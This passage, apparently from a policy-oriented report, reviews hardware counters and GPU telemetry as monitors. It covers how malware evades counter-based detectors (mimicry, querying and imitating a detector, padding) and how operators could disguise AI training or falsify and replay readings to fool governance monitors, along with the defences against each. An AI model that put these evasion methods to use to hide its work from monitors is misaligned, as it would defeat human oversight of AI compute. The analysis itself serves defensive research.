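Both companies still offered TDT in late 2025. Intel listed Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Trend Micro and ESET among the security companies that use at least part of it. CrowdStrike also uses TDT's processor readings to look for attempts to exploit bugs in programs. Intel also cites a project with MITRE, an American research organisation, that matched 30 security features of Intel's business PCs to known attack methods. Because the project covered all these features together, it does not show how well the counters work on their own.

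According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender turns on the mining detector by default on laptops, tablets and desktops with Intel Core processors from about 2015 onwards. The ransomware detector needs slightly newer processors. TDT does not support server processors, including Intel's Xeon line, and Microsoft does not support it on Windows Server, so the best-known commercial use of counters as a security monitor does not extend to data centres.

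## How does malware evade counter-based detectors, and do the defences hold?

Kosasih's hidden cache attacks and the ransomware inside Notepad++ escaped detection because most of the activity came from a harmless program. Both are forms of mimicry, which David Wagner and Paolo Soto described in 2002 for detectors that monitored system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system). Those detectors raised an alarm when the calls came in an unusual order. Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could make the order look normal and still carry out the attack.

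Mimicry can work against any monitor that classifies programs by their behaviour. Such a monitor reduces each program to a few measurements, and many different programs produce similar measurements. If a malicious program's measurements resemble those of a permitted program, the monitor cannot distinguish between them.

In *RHMD* (2017), Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues accept that an attacker with unlimited time can always evade detection by running a normal program that advances the malware very slowly. They point out that every anomaly detector has this weakness, whether or not it uses counters. The useful measure of a defence is therefore how much evading it slows the malware and how much the attacker has to know.

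One advantage of counters over file scanning is that a disguise has to run to affect them, because they record only what the processor does. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) describes attacks in which adding a few meaningless bytes to a file changes a classifier's verdict. Those bytes never have to run, so they don't slow the malware down.

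### What the attacker has to work with

Aryal and colleagues classify attackers by what they know about a detector and what they can change. Three kinds of access matter most for counter-based detectors.

| What the attacker has | What it makes possible | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the events and the method | A disguise designed for those events | Secret events, more events, a random choice of events |
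| A copy of the detector to test against | Learning how the detector behaves and checking each disguise | Retraining, switching between detectors, changing the detector over time |
| Control of the operating system | False readings, or no detector at all | Reading the counters outside the operating system |

Malware can also shift its counter readings without any of this access. Malware writers often obfuscate their code, rewriting it in a confusing form to get past file scanners, and the rewritten code may run differently. *Obfuscation-Resistant Hardware Malware Detection* (He, Fernandes and Sayadi, 2025) studies how obfuscation affects counter-based detectors and proposes a defence that uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to recover clean data from distorted data.

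However, random changes don't reliably evade a detector. When Khasawneh and colleagues added randomly chosen instructions to malware, their detectors still caught it.

### Attackers who know which events are counted

Tang and colleagues tested mimicry against their own detector, which was built to catch attacks on Internet Explorer. They assumed the attacker knew which four events the detector counted, which they considered generous to the attacker because a processor offers hundreds. They padded the downloader stage of the attack with instructions that did nothing useful, so that its counts came closer to the browser's.

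In the worst case, the detector's AUC fell by 6.5%. If the detector started from its best score of 0.995, the chance that a clean sample looked more suspicious than a malicious one would have risen from 0.5% to about 7%.

The padding was hard to control because most of it changed several counts at once, and beyond a certain amount it made the code look more suspicious again. But the researchers tested each kind of padding separately and expected a combination to work better, so the damage could exceed 6.5%.

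Tang and colleagues also described a stronger attack, called grafting, but did not build it. The attacker mixes malicious code with code from the program under attack, so they don't need to know which events the detector counts. Tang and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult in an exploit, which often must fit into a small space and finish quickly. A complete program has neither limit, which may be why Kosasih could hide attacks so well inside a compiler benchmark.

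### Secret events and larger sets of events

As one defence, Tang and colleagues propose counting events that the chip maker has never documented. They compare this to the power controllers in modern processors, which use unpublished activity readings and rules that outsiders have found hard to work out.

Keeping the counted events secret would make it harder to design a disguise in advance, but the researchers did not test this, and the events may not stay secret. Lindsay and colleagues showed on Intel's Haswell chips that careful measurement can uncover undocumented features. A secret event's count may also rise and fall with a public one's, in which case a disguise for the public event would partly hide the secret one. Only the chip maker, or a company it trusts, could build such a detector.

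Tang and colleagues also suggest alternating between two sets of four events, so that the attacker has to disguise eight events. This requires more frequent sampling, which slows the computer down, and each count becomes an estimate because the detector measures each event only half the time.

Another suggested defence is to train many models on different events and choose between them at random. If each model uses four events and one of four observation lengths, a pool of 10 events allows 840 models and a pool of 20 allows 19,380.

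The protection is weaker than those totals imply, because many of the models would share most of their events and classify programs the same way, so malware that evades one could evade many others. Some would also detect malware poorly. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Adobe's PDF reader, the AUC for the final stage of the attack ranged from 0.77 to 0.91 across three sets of events, all of which they had chosen for being informative.

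### Attackers who can test against a copy

An attacker may not need inside knowledge of a detector that is sold commercially. Anyone who buys a computer with Intel's TDT and compatible security software can run programs on it and see which ones the software blocks.

Khasawneh and colleagues tested what an attacker could do without a detector's training data, seeing only whether it labelled each program malicious or harmless. They used 3,000 malware samples and 554 harmless Windows programs, and built detectors based on the mix of instructions, patterns of memory use, or processor events such as branches. They then trained a second classifier on a detector's labels to imitate that detector.

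The attacker's imitation of a simple linear detector agreed with the original more than 99% of the time. In separate experiments, the attacker worked out which kind of reading the detector used and how much of a program's run it examined before each decision. This was easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers assumed the attacker's list of candidate readings included the right one.

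The researchers then used the imitation to choose extra instructions that made malware look harmless without changing what it did. Most of the modified malware evaded the linear detector while running only about 10% slower. A neural network detector was somewhat harder to evade, but malware with slightly more added code evaded it 80% of the time.

A 10% slowdown is small, even for a cryptocurrency miner. *Efficient Hardware Malware Detectors That are Resilient to Adversarial Evasion* (Islam, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) later introduced a form of disguise that slows malware less. According to Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues, it cut the slowdown by more than 80% compared with one earlier method and by more than 60% compared with another.

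These results depend on the attacker being able to query the detector. Khasawneh and colleagues note that imitating it without queries is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. A company that keeps its detector on its own servers and hides the verdicts is therefore much better protected than one that sells it to the public.

### Retraining on evasive malware

Khasawneh and colleagues found that adding evasive samples to the training data did not work for the linear detector. As it caught more evasive malware, it missed more ordinary malware, because no single straight boundary could separate both kinds from harmless programs.

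The neural network did much better. With even a small share of evasive samples in its training data, it caught this malware and still recognised ordinary malware and harmless programs. But the researchers could then imitate the retrained network and evade it again. They repeated this cycle of retraining and evasion, and by the seventh generation they could no longer train the network to separate malware from harmless software.

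The researchers suggest that either the malware had become indistinguishable from harmless programs by this measure, or the network was too simple to represent such a complicated boundary. A larger network would help only in the second case. Each round also slowed the malware further, so a real attacker might have given up before the seventh round.

*HMD-Hardener*, a 2021 conference paper, reports that an attack lowered a detector's accuracy from 82% to 18.1%, and that one round of retraining raised it to 81.2%. The detector could therefore learn to handle that attack, but a single round doesn't show how well it would do against an attacker who adapted to the retrained version.

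Defenders can also produce evasive samples themselves instead of waiting for attackers. *EVAX* (2026), which appeared at a conference in 2022, does this for attacks on the processor. It trains two models against each other. One generates artificial attack samples, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves whenever the other model mistakes its samples for real ones. The detector is then trained on the real and artificial samples together.

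*EVAX* raises four false alarms per million instructions, according to an abstract listed by CPS-VO, an online research archive. A modern processor core can execute more than a billion instructions a second, so this could mean thousands of false alarms every second. No person could investigate that many, but *EVAX* responds automatically by switching on protections that slow the processor. How much the false alarms slow it depends on how long the protections stay on.

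Retraining, even on better samples, helps only if the counter readings for attacks still differ from those for benign programs. Kosasih ran into this limit with the hidden cache attacks.

### Why random switching helps

Khasawneh and colleagues' defence keeps several detectors and chooses between them at random as a program runs, so the attacker can't predict which one will make the next decision. The detectors use different readings or examine different lengths of a run.

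With enough queries, an attacker can imitate a single fixed detector almost perfectly, however complicated it is. A monitor that switches evenly between two detectors is harder to imitate, because its verdict varies on any program they disagree about. An imitation that always gives the same answer for such a program will be wrong half the time. If the detectors disagree on a share D of all programs, the imitation's error rate is therefore at least D/2.

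The defender pays for this in accuracy. If the monitor uses each detector with probability pᵢ, and that detector's error rate is eᵢ, the monitor's error rate is the weighted average:

e = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₙeₙ

Khasawneh and colleagues give the example of a monitor that uses two detectors, with error rates of 20% and 10%, half the time each. The monitor is wrong 15% of the time, five percentage points more than the better detector alone. They put the imitation's error at between 15% and 40%, but the lower figure assumes that the two detectors never make the same mistake and so disagree on 30% of programs. If the weaker detector instead makes all of the stronger one's mistakes and some of its own, the two disagree on only 10%, and the imitation's error can be as low as 5%.

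Switching between detectors confuses an attacker only if the detectors make different mistakes, because two perfect detectors would always agree. Some loss of accuracy is therefore unavoidable, but averaging the verdicts over several intervals recovers part of it.

In the experiments, an imitation of a six-detector monitor was wrong about 25% of the time, and malware designed with such imitations could no longer hide reliably. More varied sets of detectors gave better protection. Adding a three-detector version to an open-source processor design increased the chip area by 1.72% and power use by 0.78%.

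The mathematical result limits how well an attacker can predict individual verdicts, but it doesn't rule out behaviour that all the detectors accept. Khasawneh and colleagues argue that this range of behaviour is narrower than what a single detector accepts, and that malware would have to stay within it interval after interval. They confirmed that an attacker who knows every detector in the set can still evade it by adding a disguise for each one. These disguises slow the malware a lot, and the researchers excluded this attack from those their defence was meant to stop.

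### Choosing the odds

Switching evenly among detectors uses weak ones as often as strong ones. Always using the strongest would be more accurate on ordinary malware, but predictable. Islam and Khasawneh (2022) look for the best compromise using a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a probability of using each detector and the attacker then chooses the best response. The model is Bayesian, meaning it assigns probabilities to things the defender doesn't know, such as whether the next piece of malware will be evasive.

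Abolhasani Zeraatkar and colleagues report that switching with the optimised odds caught more than 45% of the ordinary malware and 30% of the evasive malware that the earlier random switching had missed. If random switching missed 20 of every 100 evasive samples, the optimised version would catch about six of those and miss 14. An attacker with full knowledge of the system could in theory still evade it, but the effort required grows in proportion to the number of detectors.

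*Salus*, a 2024 thesis from the University of Waterloo, uses the same kind of game to choose which events to count. It argues that no single set of events works for all types of malware, even with several powerful classifiers. A processor can count only one small set at a time, so the thesis trains a separate detector for each set and calculates how often to use each one. It switches between detectors partly to improve accuracy, so the defender may benefit even when nobody is trying to evade the monitor.

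### Detectors that keep changing

*Defending Hardware-based Malware Detectors against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) proposes a related defence that changes the active classifier over time, so a disguise that evades one classifier may fail against the next. As with random switching, any weaker classifier in the collection lowers the average accuracy.

A single detector can also be made unpredictable. In *Stochastic-HMDs*, Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh propose running the processor slightly below its normal voltage during the detector's calculations. Some multiplications then come out wrong, and the errors vary between runs even with the same input. The researchers measured such errors on an Intel processor and then simulated them in a neural-network detector.

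| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation agrees with detector, attacker has the detector's training data | 99% | 86% |
| Imitation agrees with detector, attacker has other data | 99% | 75.5% |
| Evasion succeeds, attacker has the detector's training data | 84% | 5.9% |
| Evasion succeeds, attacker has other data | 81.2% | 4.2% |

The noise lowered accuracy on unmodified programs by less than two percentage points. The noisy detector caught more than 53% of the evasive malware that the researchers' best version of random switching missed. It needed one model instead of several, and the lower voltage cut power use by about 15%.

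These are the best results of any defence discussed here, but the researchers used the attack method developed for detectors without noise and did not test one designed to cope with noise. The dataset also had five malware samples for every harmless program, so a two-point fall in accuracy could mean a rise of up to 12 points in the false positive rate. The right voltage also varies between chips and with temperature, so every device would need its own calibration.

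### Did the modified malware still work?

To fool an image classifier, an attacker only has to make changes that people won't notice. Aryal and colleagues point out that changes to malware must also leave it able to run and do its job. A researcher who only edits the numbers in a table of counter readings may create a combination that no working program could produce, and so overstate the attacker's power.

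Most of the main studies avoided this mistake, but they differed in what they ran and how they measured it.

| Study | What the researchers ran | Where the readings came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Padded code from one stage of an exploit | Performance counters in a virtual machine |
| Khasawneh and colleagues | Real malware, with instructions added as it ran | A software tool that traces instructions |
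| *Stochastic-HMDs* | Malware modified in the same way | A software tool, with simulated noise in the detector |
| Kosasih | Working cache attacks inside a benchmark program | Performance counters on a laptop |

An attacker can't write values directly into the counters, so *HMD-Hardener* wraps extra code around a program to produce the desired readings.

The software traces are a more serious limitation because they are exact and repeatable, whereas real counters vary from run to run. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh avoided counters because of this variation, citing Das and colleagues. Noise in real readings might make a detector harder to imitate, but it would also make the detector less accurate, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger.

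Khasawneh and colleagues also ran all their evasion tests on the detector that used the mix of instructions. Adding an instruction changes that mix directly, but its effect on the caches or the branch predictor is much harder to control, as Tang and colleagues found with their padding. Evading a detector that relies on cache or branch events may therefore require more than a 10% slowdown. Kosasih's attacks used real counters, including cache events, and evaded detection completely, but with a much greater slowdown.

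There is therefore fairly strong evidence that an attacker who has a copy of a detector to test against can usually evade it if it has no special defences. The evidence for the defences is weaker, because in most cases only their inventors have tested them. As with hidden mining, the slowdown would matter most to someone disguising a large computation, such as AI training.

### When the operating system can't be trusted

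All these defences depend on genuine readings. A detector that runs as ordinary security software receives its counts through the operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change the numbers before they reach the detector, stop the counters or shut the detector down. Retraining and random switching don't help when the classifier is analysing false data.

Rootkits already have enough control to falsify counter readings. Singh and colleagues' detector recognised several rootkit families from their effect on the counts, but only because those rootkits did not alter the readings. A rootkit that falsifies them has no meaningful detection rate, because its author decides what data the detector receives.

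The defence is to collect and analyse the counts somewhere the operating system can't reach. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh discuss running the detector on a separate processor or in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the main processor. Their defence needs one of these anyway, because an attacker who could reset the voltage could turn it off. Pott and colleagues' enclave monitor follows the same principle.

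*Silent Blindness* (2026) examines how a detector built in hardware can fail when its own circuits develop a fault. In a decision tree that used four counters, the worst single fault lowered the detection rate from 97.0% to 36.9%, but faults at only 3.9% of the 3,910 possible locations led to missed malware. A much smaller design had 25 possible fault locations. Faults at 28% of them let malware through, and faults at another 44% caused denial of service.

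Decision trees were safer on average because they spread a decision over many simple comparisons, whereas a detector that uses a weighted sum of readings can fail badly if one of its few learned weights is wrong. Across the designs tested, 5.7% of faults were critical in tree-based detectors, compared with 14.3% in those based on weighted sums. A faulty detector of either kind may keep running and label malware as harmless, so its owner would have to test it regularly with known malware to notice the problem.

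## Can GPU telemetry tell AI training from other work?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) described it as an open question whether a chip's work could be reliably sorted into training, inference and computing unrelated to AI. Two years later, Rahman and Tajdari reported a detector that recognises training with 98.2% accuracy, using only readings that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide. Zhou and colleagues got much weaker results for malware, but training should be easier to recognise for physical reasons.

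### Why training should leave a mark

Zhou and colleagues blamed their poor results on the semantic gap, meaning that two programs can do the same work for opposite purposes. This is less of a problem for detecting training, because training is defined by what a program computes, whatever its owner intends. A program that never changes a model's weights, for example, isn't training that model.

In a neural network, each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Inference does this layer by layer from first to last, which is called the forward pass. Training adds a backward pass from last to first. At each layer, the chip works out how the model's error depends on that layer's weights, and also how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each of these two calculations costs about as much as the original multiplication. If the forward pass costs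 C, the cost of processing the same text is therefore:

inference: C

training: C + 2C = 3C

Updating the weights adds a little more. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training must therefore use about three times as much energy as inference on the same text, and that an operator can't remove the difference without giving up the weight updates. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres, where inference drew less power than training.

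The argument is sound for energy per page of text, but a monitor doesn't measure how many pages a GPU has processed. Training on 1,000 pages and inference on 3,000 could use the same energy. Training's threefold energy use per page limits how much training an operator can do with a given energy supply, but it doesn't show which kind of work a GPU is doing.

In another experiment in the paper, the researchers ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100, a data-centre GPU, and compared their arithmetic intensity, the number of calculations per byte moved from memory. About 35% fell within the range for training. For example, when a language model processes a prompt, its arithmetic intensity can match that of training almost exactly.

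Changes over time are more informative because training repeats a cycle of forward pass, backward pass and weight update, which can make power draw and other readings rise and fall regularly. The current-probe study *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* found that the weight update made training particularly easy to recognise.

### Recognising which network a GPU is training

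Some earlier research on GPU telemetry had a different aim. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs from a computer cluster at MIT. MIT says recognising jobs could help data centres match them to suitable hardware. (This is not the Tang who built the browser detector.)

Every labelled job trained one of 26 types of neural network. Classifiers had to identify the type from one minute of seven GPU readings, including utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw. The group's best classifier, a random forest, was right 93.0% of the time on the middle minute of each job. The best result on the first minute was 83.2%, possibly because loading data produces similar readings for every type of network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites later classifiers that reached 95% on these data across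 ten network designs.

These scores may be somewhat inflated. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings because many jobs used several GPUs. The researchers used 80% of the recordings for training and 20% for testing, but they do not say whether they kept recordings from the same job together. If they did not, the test may have included near-copies of the training data.

The labelled data includes no inference, so this work can't show whether telemetry separates training from inference. Its readings contain no weights or training data, so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving. But very similar readings revealed the type of network about nine times in ten, so a company with a secret design might still object to sharing them.

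### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the GPU. They made 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four generations, ranging from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data-centre model.

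| Type of work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion weights |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of evasion strategy |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image generation, speech recognition |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video processing, idle GPUs |

The researchers divided the runs into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each. Most were simple statistics, such as a reading's average or range, and others measured how regularly a reading repeated. The researchers trained a random forest to label each window as training or not.

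The random forest labelled 98.2% of windows correctly, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. With five-second windows, its accuracy was still 98.15%. A linear classifier reached only 89.8%, so checking whether one reading is higher is not enough to tell training from other work.

The paper presents these figures as results for undisguised work, but they come from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include most of the disguised training. In this test, the detector's training data usually included other runs that used the same disguises.

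The researchers kept all windows from the same run together when splitting the data, which avoids the most obvious form of leakage. However, they ran each workload about nine times on average, so the training data often included other runs of the workload being tested. In a stricter test on undisguised work, they left one whole workload out of the training data at a time, and average accuracy was still 97.6%. This suggests the detector had learned something general about AI training, although some of the omitted workloads were closely related to ones that remained in the training data, such as a larger version of the same language model.

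The detector also worked on GPUs outside its training data, provided that the researchers had trained it on a variety of others. When they left out one of the nine GPU models, accuracy on that model was at least 99.4%. Detectors trained on a single consumer GPU did much worse, and were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs. Gangwal and colleagues' mining detector was useless on a processor model that was not in its training data.

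Oddly, the detector scored higher on GPU models excluded from its training data than in the main test, where the training data included all nine models. The two tests probably used different sets of runs, and the excluded GPUs were running kinds of workload that were already in the training data. The main test's 98.2% is therefore a better guide to general performance than the near-perfect scores on excluded GPUs.

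### Five rounds of evasion

The researchers then tested the detector against attempts to hide training. In each of five rounds, they wrote new evasion strategies, tested the existing detector on them and then retrained it. The fifth round simulated an evader who had studied the detector's internal workings.

To measure how well the detector worked on new strategies, they trained it on all but one family of strategies and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the range of detection rates in each round.

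| Round | Detector trained without disguises | Detector from the previous round | Retrained detector, on a strategy it had not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | – | 59–100% |
| 2 | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, evader has studied the detector | – | 6–100% | 43–87% |

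A detector trained only on ordinary work was easy to fool. After the researchers added examples of an evasion strategy to the training data, the detector caught every further use of that strategy. Its average detection rate on unseen strategies was 95.2%, or 92.2% including evaders who had studied the detector.

These averages give each family of strategies equal weight, so they describe an evader who picks one at random. A real evader would try to pick the best. The most successful strategy that required no knowledge of the detector was caught only 59% of the time.

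To get the 43–87% in the last row, the researchers took strategies from evaders who had studied the round-four detector and tested them on a newer version, but they did not let an evader study the newer version and try again. Khasawneh and colleagues did repeat that cycle with malware, and by the seventh generation retraining the detector no longer worked. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that further rounds are needed to find out whether an evader with this kind of access can always evade detection.

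They describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. But they have released their classifier publicly and invited others to attack it, so a regulator that used the published version would be in that scenario from the start. The regulator could train a private version instead, though Khasawneh and colleagues showed that an attacker who sees a detector's classifications can build a close imitation of it.

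### Monitoring a whole fleet

With a false positive rate of 3.06%, most alarms would be false in a large fleet where few GPUs are training. Suppose a company has 100,000 GPUs, of which 100 are secretly training and the rest are running inference or other work. In a single 30-second window, the detector would flag 99 of the 100 GPUs that are training and about 3,060 of the others. Only about 3% of the alarms would be real, by the same base-rate formula as for malware.

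With one check every 30 seconds, the fleet would produce about 8.8 million false alarms a day. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the alarms in any window to be real.

Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to lower the detector's threshold, accepting more false alarms to catch every case. But because such cases are so rare, the regulator would probably need to raise the threshold, as with rare malware.

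Training a large model occupies many GPUs for days or weeks, so a regulator can combine many readings rather than act on a single window. If errors were independent, training would be easy to tell apart from harmless work, because the detector would flag about 99 of every 100 GPUs in a training job at any moment and about three of every 100 in a harmless one.

As with malware, though, the errors are unlikely to be independent, because GPUs that serve the same model do similar work. If some harmless workloads consistently look like training, combining readings won't correct the mistake, and an investigator would have to examine each workload.

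*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a monitor that reads a GPU's current and judges successive windows together. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a large improvement on raising alarms in 3% of all windows, but it would still mean almost three alarms a day for each GPU.

### Would more detailed counters help?

The nine readings are coarse. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE (2026), which reads 24 counters for each GPU operation, identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. However, a task that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes with WAVE running.

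WAVE's published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, checks whether a model is at least, or at most, as large as someone claims. This is a different task from the detector's, so their accuracy figures are not comparable. WAVE searches for a model that would break the claim but still fit the counter readings. A customer could use the "at least" check to find out whether a cloud company is serving a smaller model than the customer paid for. WAVE was tested with claims 25% below and 25% above the true size.

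The slowdown rules out continuous monitoring with WAVE, but a verifier could use the minimum-size check for spot checks, since it requires the model to generate only two tokens (short pieces of text). If the verifier checked one request in 10,000, the average slowdown would be about 0.5% at most. But the operator could easily notice a request that takes many times longer than usual, so a spot check might reveal little about what the GPU does at other times.

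*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses GPU counters to detect tampering. It compares a program's readings with recordings of the same program made under trusted conditions. It divides the program into short segments, marking the boundaries so that the two recordings line up, and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. The researchers tested it against four kinds of attack on two GPU models.

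| Attack | Average detection rate | Average false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting memory to run foreign code | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping part of a neural network | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing down other programs | 100% | 4% |

One sorting program had a higher than average false positive rate of 25%, because it finished too quickly for the counters to produce enough readings for a reliable comparison. Running an unrelated program on the same GPU also made the readings less like the reference, which could cause more false positives.

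Almusaddar and colleagues found that NVIDIA's tools read the counters too slowly for short programs and restrict which events a user can record together. Data centres also often disable access to GPU counters, since one customer could use them to spy on another. The researchers designed extra circuitry to do the checking inside the GPU. In a simulation of a much older NVIDIA chip, this circuitry slowed programs by 4.6% on average, which suggests that the huge slowdown with WAVE comes largely from the profiling tool rather than the counting itself. However, only a chip maker could build this circuitry into a GPU.

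A verifier could use a similar method to check declared work if it had a reference recording for every program the operator declared. But ShadowScope relies on the program's owner to insert the markers and assumes that the attacker cannot alter the readings. Those assumptions are reasonable against an outside attacker, but much less so when the owner is the suspect.

### Are defenders favoured?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage, especially on computers with several data-centre GPUs. On those computers, their detector caught at least 99.6% of disguised training, even when the disguise used a strategy it had not seen. The GPUs have to exchange data as they train, which gives the detector more to recognise. The result matters because developers train leading AI models on multiple GPUs.

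However, the largest computers in the study had eight GPUs, and the multi-GPU result is based on only four families of strategy. Training leading models takes far more GPUs, spread over many computers and connected by different kinds of network. The researchers expect training at that scale to remain distinctive because it requires so much communication. That is plausible, but a larger system also gives an operator more ways to arrange the work, and the experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

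The researchers also tested a narrow range of ordinary work, leaving out inference for many users at once and large data-processing jobs, both common in data centres. A detector's false positive rate depends on the harmless work it monitors, so the 3.06% might not hold in a real data centre. The malware detector test by He and colleagues had the same weakness.

The same two researchers wrote both the detector and the disguises. They worked within PyTorch, a standard software library for AI, and did not test disguises that use custom GPU programs. A motivated independent team might find strategies they did not think of.

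They argue that hiding training would be uneconomic for the largest models, but do not report how much any of their disguises slowed training. As with malware and hidden mining, this slowdown matters as much as the detection rate. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs could hide training only by slowing it to 1% of full speed, it would still have the equivalent of 1,000 GPUs, which might or might not be enough to matter.

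The paper does include one indirect measure of the extra resources the disguises used. For 49 workloads on a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket. Excluding the GPU, the computer drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180–230 watts with some of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The GPU's telemetry did not show this extra activity, so a monitor that combined it with wall-socket readings would have caught some evasion that the GPU readings missed.

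All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors its customers, because it can collect the telemetry itself. It is much harder to justify when the data centre's operator is the suspect, so Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that remain available when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted.

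There is fairly good evidence that a cloud company could detect a customer training a model on rented GPUs if the customer has never seen the detector. The evidence is much weaker that training could be detected when the operator has a copy of the detector and can keep revising their methods.

### How would the detector label reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to improve language models. The model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers is inference, and adjusting the weights is training, so one project combines both.

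The study's workloads include no reinforcement learning. The closest cases are two families of evasion strategy that mix inference with weight updates. The detector trained without disguised workloads caught 52–60% of these. After retraining on other evasion strategies, it caught 100% of one family and 87.3% of the other. Ordinary reinforcement learning might be easier to detect because it isn't disguised, but it can include long periods when the GPU only generates text.

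Suppose a GPU spends 80% of its time generating answers and 20% updating weights, in phases of several minutes each. At the published error rates, the detector would flag about 22% of its windows as training, compared with 3% for a GPU that never trains. A rule that required most windows to be flagged would miss this GPU. A rule that required only one would catch it, but if errors were independent, within an hour it would also catch 98% of GPUs that never train. A cut-off of 10% of windows over a day would separate the two, provided that no harmless workload looks like training much more often than average.

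Companies can also split training between GPUs, with some only generating answers and others only updating weights. A detector that examines one GPU at a time would then probably label the first group as inference. Those GPUs are in fact running inference, but the label is misleading about the project because their answers are used only to train the model.

The detector could still reveal that training was taking place, because it would flag the GPUs that update the weights. But a verifier who counted only those GPUs would underestimate the scale. If 80% of the GPUs were generating answers, the verifier would miss that share of the project's GPU time. To count the GPUs generating answers, the verifier would need evidence that connects them to the flagged ones, such as regular transfers of new weights from the flagged GPUs.

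## What if the operator falsifies the readings?

The GPU classifiers in the previous section worked from genuine readings, but whether a verifier can count on getting them depends on what the evader controls. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. A cloud customer rents GPUs and controls only the software it runs on them. A hardware operator owns or runs the machines, and so also controls the operating system, the job schedule and every program that reads the chip's sensors.

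### Customers and owners

A cloud company can usually collect its own readings from the GPUs it rents out, but its choice of method matters. Some companies assign a whole GPU to one customer's virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the GPU can then be accessed only by the driver (the software that controls it) inside that virtual machine. A customer with full control of the virtual machine might be able to alter what the driver reports. The company can avoid this risk by taking readings through the server's management processor, a small separate computer that technicians use to check servers remotely.

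An owner can interfere with the readings at any point. Saleh K. Monfared and colleagues note that an owner with full privileges on the host computer can reset a GPU's counters, forge their values or suppress them. The owner could also replay readings from permitted work while the chip does something else.

A better classifier doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help against malware that controls the operating system. Suppose the owner replays a recording of ordinary inference during a secret training run. The classifier then analyses real inference, so Rahman and Tajdari's would flag about 3% of the windows, as it does for other harmless work. In general, the detection rate for the hidden training falls to the classifier's false positive rate, which a better classifier would lower further.

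### Three guarantees

Rahman and Tajdari list three guarantees that hardware would have to provide before their classifier could monitor an owner.

The monitor has to read the values from a place where the owner's software cannot change them, such as an isolated area within the GPU's firmware.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes how chips could sign their reports. Each chip holds a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip, and uses it to sign every report. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes a report on the way to the verifier, the check fails.

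A signature alone does not stop the operator from replaying an old report, because the old signature is still valid. The verifier can prevent this by sending a new random number with each request and requiring the chip to include it in the report before signing. NVIDIA uses a related method to protect data travelling between a processor and a GPU. Both ends count the messages, and the GPU rejects a repeated message because it no longer matches the GPU's count.

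The monitoring software needs to be verified, because otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference. One of two techniques that address this is secure boot, in which a device checks the manufacturer's signature on each piece of software before running it. The first check relies on something permanent in the hardware, and each approved program then checks the next. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs start from a key fused into the chip and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

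Secure boot happens inside the device, so an outsider also needs attestation, a signed statement from the device about which software and settings it is using. The verifier compares the statement with a list of approved versions. A match confirms that an approved version is running, but not that it is free of bugs.

A verifier that runs the classifier on its own computer does not need to verify monitoring software at the data centre. However, the owner must then hand over the readings instead of just a verdict, which reveals more about the work.

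Even with all three guarantees, the verifier learns only about chips that send reports. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could leave some machines out of its reports. They therefore treat proof of which chips belong to a cluster as a separate problem.

### How ready is chip-level monitoring?

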